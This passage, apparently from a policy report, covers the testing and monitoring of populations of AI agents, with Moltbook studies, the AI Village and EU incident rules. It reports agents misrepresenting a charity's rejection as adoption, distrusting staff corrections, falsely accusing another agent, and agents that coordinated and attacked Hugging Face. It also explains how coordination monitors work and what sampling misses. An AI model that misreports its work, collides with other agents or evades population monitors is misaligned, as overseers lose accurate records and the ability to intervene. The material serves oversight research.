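In the second stage, the tester uses the measured responses to simulate groups of many sizes and mixtures. The tester then repeats each simulation with slightly different response probabilities, within their margins of error, to find which forecasts are fragile. These small changes will alter the outcome for groups near a tipping point but hardly affect other groups. The simulations can rule out a bad outcome only if the measured responses cover everything that affects the group's behavior. For example, they would not account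 for a persuasive message that changes several agents' minds at once, unless the tester had measured the response to that message.

The third stage checks the forecasts against small live groups. The tester should write down the forecasts before running any groups, then test some mixtures where the simulated outcome is clear, some near the tipping points and some chosen at random. Testing only groups of copies is not enough, because self-play can give misleading results for mixed groups. The tester should compare the spread of outcomes as well as the average, since errors about individual agents can cancel out in the average.

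Twenty runs per mixture will expose a badly wrong forecast. If the forecast is a 10 percent failure rate and 8 of 20 groups fail, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because 8 or more failures would occur only about 0.04 percent of the time if it were right. But twenty runs can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. When a forecast fails, the tester can take situations from the live run, show them to a single agent again, and look for something the first measurements missed. If better measurements don't fix the forecast, the tester has to rely on tests of live groups in such cases.

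The fourth stage tests larger and mixed groups where forecasts failed, or where a failure would do severe harm even if the forecast looks good. Group size matters because a problem can be absent with 4 agents and obvious with 64.

Testers can find rare group failures in fewer runs by planting the event that triggers them. Suppose one agent posts a false security alert in 1 run out of 1,000, and the group then shuts down a service half of the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so the tester would need about 6,000 ordinary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a shutdown at least once. If the tester plants the false alert, five runs give a 97 percent chance. The tester can then calculate the overall rate by multiplying the group's failure rate after an alert by the rate at which a single agent posts one, which is far easier to measure.

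This estimate covers only the triggers that the tester planted. Large live tests also can't rule out failures with partners not in the test, or with a model that a developer has since updated.

### What official guidance asks for

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also recommend four stages, but theirs begin with live agents. The stages are simplified scenarios, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a limited pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. They recommend that organizations investigate any difference in results between stages before moving on. They warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once it is reduced.

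They doubt that tests with individual prompts can reveal how a group will develop, because nobody could explore all the possible histories manually. That is right for agents with long memories, but for simple decisions a program can explore them, as Baumann and Starnini showed with two million queries per post. An organization could combine the two approaches by measuring single agents first to decide which scenarios to simulate.

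Much of the 2025 advice is about how to run the tests. Agents should have the same configuration as in deployment, because a new tool or a reworded prompt in effect makes a different agent. A tester can reword the prompts without changing their meaning and see whether the group's behavior changes. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer planted faults and adversarial tests to many repeats under normal conditions. They want adversarial testers to be independent of the development team, or to have incentives to find real problems, because developers have deadlines.

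To allow for the gap between simulation and the real world, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, whose size is a matter of judgment. If a group fails in 0.2 percent of simulated runs and the factor is 5, the organization should plan for a failure rate of 1 percent. If no simulated run fails, this method gives an estimate of zero, however large the factor. After 3,000 runs without a failure, it would be safer to multiply the highest plausible rate, 0.1 percent, by 5, which gives 0.5 percent.

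The 2026 report from Reid and colleagues comes from the same institute as the 2025 analysis, so their agreement is not independent support. The 2026 report adds tests that inject faults, such as a missing teammate, a corrupted result or a malformed message, where agents hand over work, and then measure whether the group contains or amplifies them. It also warns that language models used as graders may make the same mistakes as the agents they assess. The 2025 analysis recommends checking graders against human readers, and repeating the check whenever the tasks, the network or the models change.

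The Australian report describes who can act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations. It summarizes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 countries back. The 2026 report found that agents' failures pose distinct risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. Identifying these risks is not enough to specify a test for them.

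Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers of the most advanced models should consider tendencies such as collusion and conflict with other AI systems when they look for serious risks. A developer could study either tendency with one agent and scripted partners, and so could consider both without testing a group.

### The case against requiring group tests

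Governments could require developers to test groups of agents before releasing a model, but one objection is the cost. According to an Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026), a run of either Vending-Bench 2 or the Arena takes 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks listed take 175 or fewer. But group tests vary widely in price, and He and colleagues ran thousands of short games between models for about 170 dollars. The first three stages would also limit how many long runs a developer has to pay for. Nobody could test every mixture, and cost is a good reason not to try, but it is a weak reason to skip testing a few dangerous cases.

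A more serious objection is that the partners in a developer's test may be nothing like the ones its agents will meet. The 2026 report describes a wide gap between what evaluations cover and what happens in deployment, and a model that passes an unrealistic test may be trusted too much. This is a reason to treat a pass as weak evidence, but a failure still shows that the model can go wrong in a group. The developer also knows one kind of partner exactly, copies of the model itself, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model.

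Others would leave group tests to the companies that deploy agents, since those companies choose the prompts, the tools and the other members of a team. This works best when one organization controls every agent. In a marketplace that several companies share, each can test only its own agents unless they agree to test together. On the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole group. Reid and colleagues build their framework on these three settings.

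Deployers also can't retrain the model. Anthropic could remove the training it blamed for the Arena misconduct, but a company that rents Claude can only change its instructions or choose another model. If deployers had to do all the testing, thousands of them would repeat the same measurements, which the model's developer could make once and publish.

A requirement could also take effect before anyone has a sound method for meeting it. Reid and colleagues call for new standards for evaluating groups of agents, and they report that many agent projects already stall because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible activities they can't list. Requiring developers to certify their models as safe in any group would make this worse, because no test could support such a certificate.

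A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Developers could publish how their models respond to other agents and test groups of copies with and without the safeguards that customers will have. A company that builds a team of agents would test that team, and the operator of a shared marketplace would test the mixture of agents it admits. Open platforms would remain the hardest case because their mixture of agents can change every day.

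## Monitoring populations of agents after release

Even after every stage of testing, a developer releases its model into groups of agents that nobody has tested. Some of the model's future partners don't exist yet, and others belong to companies that won't share their prompts for testing. After six months of use, an agent carries notes from thousands of encounters, while most of the experiments described so far ended within hours or days. People also change how they use agents. For example, a customer may start letting an agent spend money without asking if it has made no mistakes. Someone has to monitor agents in use to learn what happens in these situations.

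### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Like tests of agents, drug trials can miss rare problems, and they seldom cover every combination of drugs that patients take. Doctors and companies therefore report suspected side effects after approval, and regulators search the reports for unusual patterns. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out that many regulated industries use incident reporting, which has been at least partly effective in managing risk.

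The comparison with drug monitoring holds for rare events and untested combinations, but it fails in other ways. A drug stays chemically the same, while a developer can change a model overnight. Misconduct can spread from agent to agent, whereas one patient's side effect doesn't usually cause another's. Regulators can turn reports into rates because they can estimate how many people take a drug, but nobody has a similar count of agents. A developer can, however, replay the situation that went wrong to a copy of the model, which doctors can't do with a patient.

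### What each instrument records

An agent identifier is a label, such as an ID attached to a request, that shows a website or service that it is dealing with an AI agent and perhaps which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that deployers, the companies that run agents for users, attach these labels so that the services receiving the requests know which agents have visited. For monitoring groups, the label should also identify the model and the owner, because 100 accounts with one owner are not 100 independent agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) proposes a check that a language model is taking part in an interaction, which would keep out simple scripts but would not show who gave the model its instructions.

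Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing them with timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, and the identity of the model and other components. Deployers have most of this information, and the providers of tools and websites have records of their side of each exchange. When two companies' agents negotiate, each company has the messages but only its own agent's instructions and memory.

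Incident reports go to a regulator or a public database after someone notices a harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that deployers may not see their agents' downstream effects, and suggests also collecting reports from other agents and filtering out spurious ones. Agents may not volunteer such reports, since investigators of the Hugging Face incident found no agents that tried to alert a person.

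Population indicators come from combining the logs of many agents. A simple one is the chance that two randomly chosen agents did the same thing:

S = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of agents and nᵢ the number that took action i. In Anthropic's experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name, S was at least 0.35. It would have been zero if every name had been different. Another indicator is the share of agents that have adopted a behavior, which a monitor can compare with a tipping point computed before release. A developer could calculate these figures for its own model, and the operator of a marketplace could do so for everyone trading there.

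### A pattern spread over many logs

Suppose 1,000 agents on a forum each vote for 10 posts a day, and 5,000 new posts appear daily, so a post gets two votes on average. One owner tells 20 of the agents to vote for the same post within ten minutes. Each agent's log still contains ten ordinary votes, so checking the agents one by one reveals nothing wrong, but grouping the votes by post reveals 20 votes for one post in ten minutes, which would practically never happen by chance.

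Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for such bursts on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. Their data covered 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts over 30 days. They flagged a post when enough different agents acted on it within a few minutes, soon after it appeared. About 98 percent of the episodes lasted less than a day, so nearly all of them would be over by the time of a weekly review.

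Flagged posts had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without a burst. Part of this difference is built in, because the researchers flagged posts for having a burst of early interactions. They also acknowledge that coordination can be innocent, as in a fan community. Agents may produce a burst without coordinating if many of them wake on the same schedule and read the same feed.

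### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, is the easiest large population of agents to observe because its posts are public. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from 175,886 agents over 78 days. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a later version of the archive with more than 3.1 million posts over 100 days.

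Even this archive has large gaps. The collector requested 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. This was enough for an ordinary day in March or April, when agents wrote about 20,000 posts. On February 9 they wrote 371,085, and the collector gathered less than 10 percent of them. A monitor with a fixed capacity will miss the most posts on the busiest days, when a sudden change in behavior is most likely. The archive is also missing comments. Of the posts that received any, only 24 percent have at least one in the archive.

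It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per account. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent. Li tried to distinguish human intervention from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so human intervention should make the timing irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3.

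Li's data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, Li classed the 15.3 percent with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent with a coefficient above 1 as influenced by people. Li also traced six of the forum's most famous episodes, including a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity, and found that none started with a clearly regular account.

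These percentages are shaky. OpenClaw agents decide at each wake-up whether to post. If an agent posts at each one with probability p, its coefficient is expected to be about

√(1 − p).

An agent that runs without interference but posts on only half of its wake-ups would therefore score about 0.71 and count as ambiguous, while a person who posts on a timer would count as autonomous. Li found no significant association between the timing classes and either the content of the posts or the accounts' owners, so neither confirms the classes. The main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. But Li writes in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that regular agents did.

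Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no outside observer can tell whether an agent wrote a single post autonomously, because its owner could always have written a private instruction that produces the same post. They think that patterns across large numbers of accounts can still be measured. In their 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, accounts with stronger signs of verification and reputation took part in twice as many communities as those with weaker signs. If their argument is right, Li can estimate which accounts are probably autonomous but cannot prove it for any of them.

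Many studies assume that no people are involved instead of checking. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as having no people in the loop, while *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) states that it did not check whether every account was nonhuman.

### What the Moltbook studies found

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured how references to 47 capabilities, from ordinary programming tools to hacking techniques, spread between communities. They borrowed R₀ from epidemiology, where it means the average number of new cases that one case causes, and estimated it as

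R₀ = 1/(1 − f),

where f is the share of agents that mentioned a capability, among those that mentioned any. For capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, f was 71.7 percent and R₀ was 3.53. For risky ones, R₀ was 1.26. As they acknowledge, this formula gives more than 1 whenever anybody mentions a capability at all, so it can't show that agents learned of it from each other. They shuffled the times of the mentions to test this. The timing of the risky mentions was no different from what chance would produce, whereas the timing of the others suggested real spread.

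The paper's conclusion that spread resists even drastic countermeasures is wrong on these figures. According to the paper, R₀ falls in proportion to transmission, so cutting transmission by 70 percent should lower R₀ for the risky category to about 0.38, and the behavior would die out. The paper instead reports 1.03, even with faster recovery added. That value matches the result of reducing f and reapplying the formula, which can never give an R₀ below 1.

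Studies of social behavior on Moltbook reach different conclusions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on their communities' norms. Li found that only about 1 percent of links between agents were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that Moltbook communities resembled each other more than Reddit communities do. These findings can all be true, because agents may adjust to votes without holding conversations.

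Estimates of how common prompt injection is also vary. Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it obey the writer. Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35 percent of posts, Zerhoudi and colleagues found related content in 1.5 percent, and an earlier analysis that Li cites found it in 2.6 percent of content. The periods and definitions differ, so a regulator comparing such figures over time would first have to settle on one definition.

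Coordinated accounts were easier to find. Four accounts wrote about 131,000 comments, nearly a third of the total in one of Li's counts, and almost all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four. The four accounts stood out because they posted so much. If the same comments had been spread over 10,000 accounts, each would have posted about 13, and only a comparison across accounts could have detected the coordination.

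None of this tests whether single-agent measurements predict how a live population behaves. Researchers generally don't know which models, prompts and memories the accounts use, so they can't test the same agents in a laboratory.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is much smaller, but outsiders can see far more of what its agents do. The research project AI Digest gives agents running on different companies' models their own computers, a group chat, email and a shared goal that lasts one to three weeks. Kozobarich followed the village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day.

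After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarizes the file when the file gets too long. Caveats tend to drop out of the summaries. If each summary kept a caveat 95 percent of the time, the caveat would have a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 summaries. In one project, the agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International politely turned it down. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest and kept repeating that claim. By the end, they were telling others that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

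The agents also trusted their shared records over people. They spent a day searching for a document that had never existed, and when staff told them this, they thought the staff were trying to deceive them. In a game about finding saboteurs, they voted out an agent that had had a technical failure. Another agent later noted that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues", although an administrator had confirmed the failure. An investigator who relied on the agents' notes would be misled about what happened, so someone outside the group has to keep the logs.

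Kozobarich attributes many of these failures to the group rather than its members. That is plausible for the Heifer claim, which passed through many agents, but nobody gave the same jobs to lone agents for comparison. She also chose striking incidents, so her account doesn't show how common such failures are. A tester could check part of her explanation on a single agent by giving it a polite rejection and reading what it writes in its memory.

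### What the rules require and what exists

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), which may delay the reporting in practice.

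Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the reporting template's deadlines, which include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident.

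These duties suit cases where a single system causes a distinct harm. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a likely causal link to its own system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If agents from five companies cause a harm together, each company may see only a weak link. A group can also do damage that never counts as serious. For example, sellers' agents that keep prices a few cents too high harm many customers slightly, and nothing on the template's list clearly covers that.

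The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice commits developers who sign it to monitoring their models after release and giving independent evaluators access. It lists model identification and incident-monitoring tools for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" as examples of safeguards but doesn't require them. It also warns that information about an incident may disappear unless companies track it beforehand.

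Public trackers collect cases that companies or journalists have disclosed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates cases in which an agent acted from those in which it was the target, a person acted on its output, or a tester provoked the behavior. This makes it harder to mistake a laboratory demonstration for a real failure. But one record can cover a whole campaign, and the registry has no count of agents that behaved well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

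### Privacy, cost, authority and delay

Logs can contain users' names, health details and business secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends redacting them and giving investigators fuller versions when a case merits it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover personal details from data that companies have pseudonymized. Many population indicators need only the time, the action and an account number, but even these can be revealing. Gautam and colleagues withheld their list of which agents follow which because it might show which people run groups of agents.

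Storing agents' logs costs far less than having a language model read them. Suppose a million agents each produce a million tokens of text a day, or about 4 terabytes in total. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one day's logs costs about 80 dollars a month. Having a model read them at a dollar per million tokens costs a million dollars a day. Reading the logs of a random 1 percent of agents would cut this to 10,000 dollars a day, but would miss all 20 coordinated voters in the earlier example about 82 percent of the time. Counting the votes on each post is cheap and covers every agent, so it makes sense to count first and have a model read only the logs behind unusual counts.

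No authority monitors all the agents, and this is harder to fix. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can come from interactions that no single organization's controls cover. A marketplace operator can monitor everything that happens in its own market, and a developer can compare all copies of its model across the customers it hosts, but neither would catch a pattern spread across several markets and several models. Governments could combine reports from the regulators of different industries, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests, but those reports would cover only harms that somebody had already noticed.

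Monitoring may also come too late. References to capabilities on Moltbook doubled roughly every 12 hours. At that rate, a behavior grows sixteenfold in two days, the shortest reporting deadline in the EU rules, so incident reports mostly help prevent repeats. To stop an incident in progress, the company that runs the agents or the platform has to watch the counts in real time and be able to cut off access. In July there was time for this, since OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for three days before they attacked Hugging Face.
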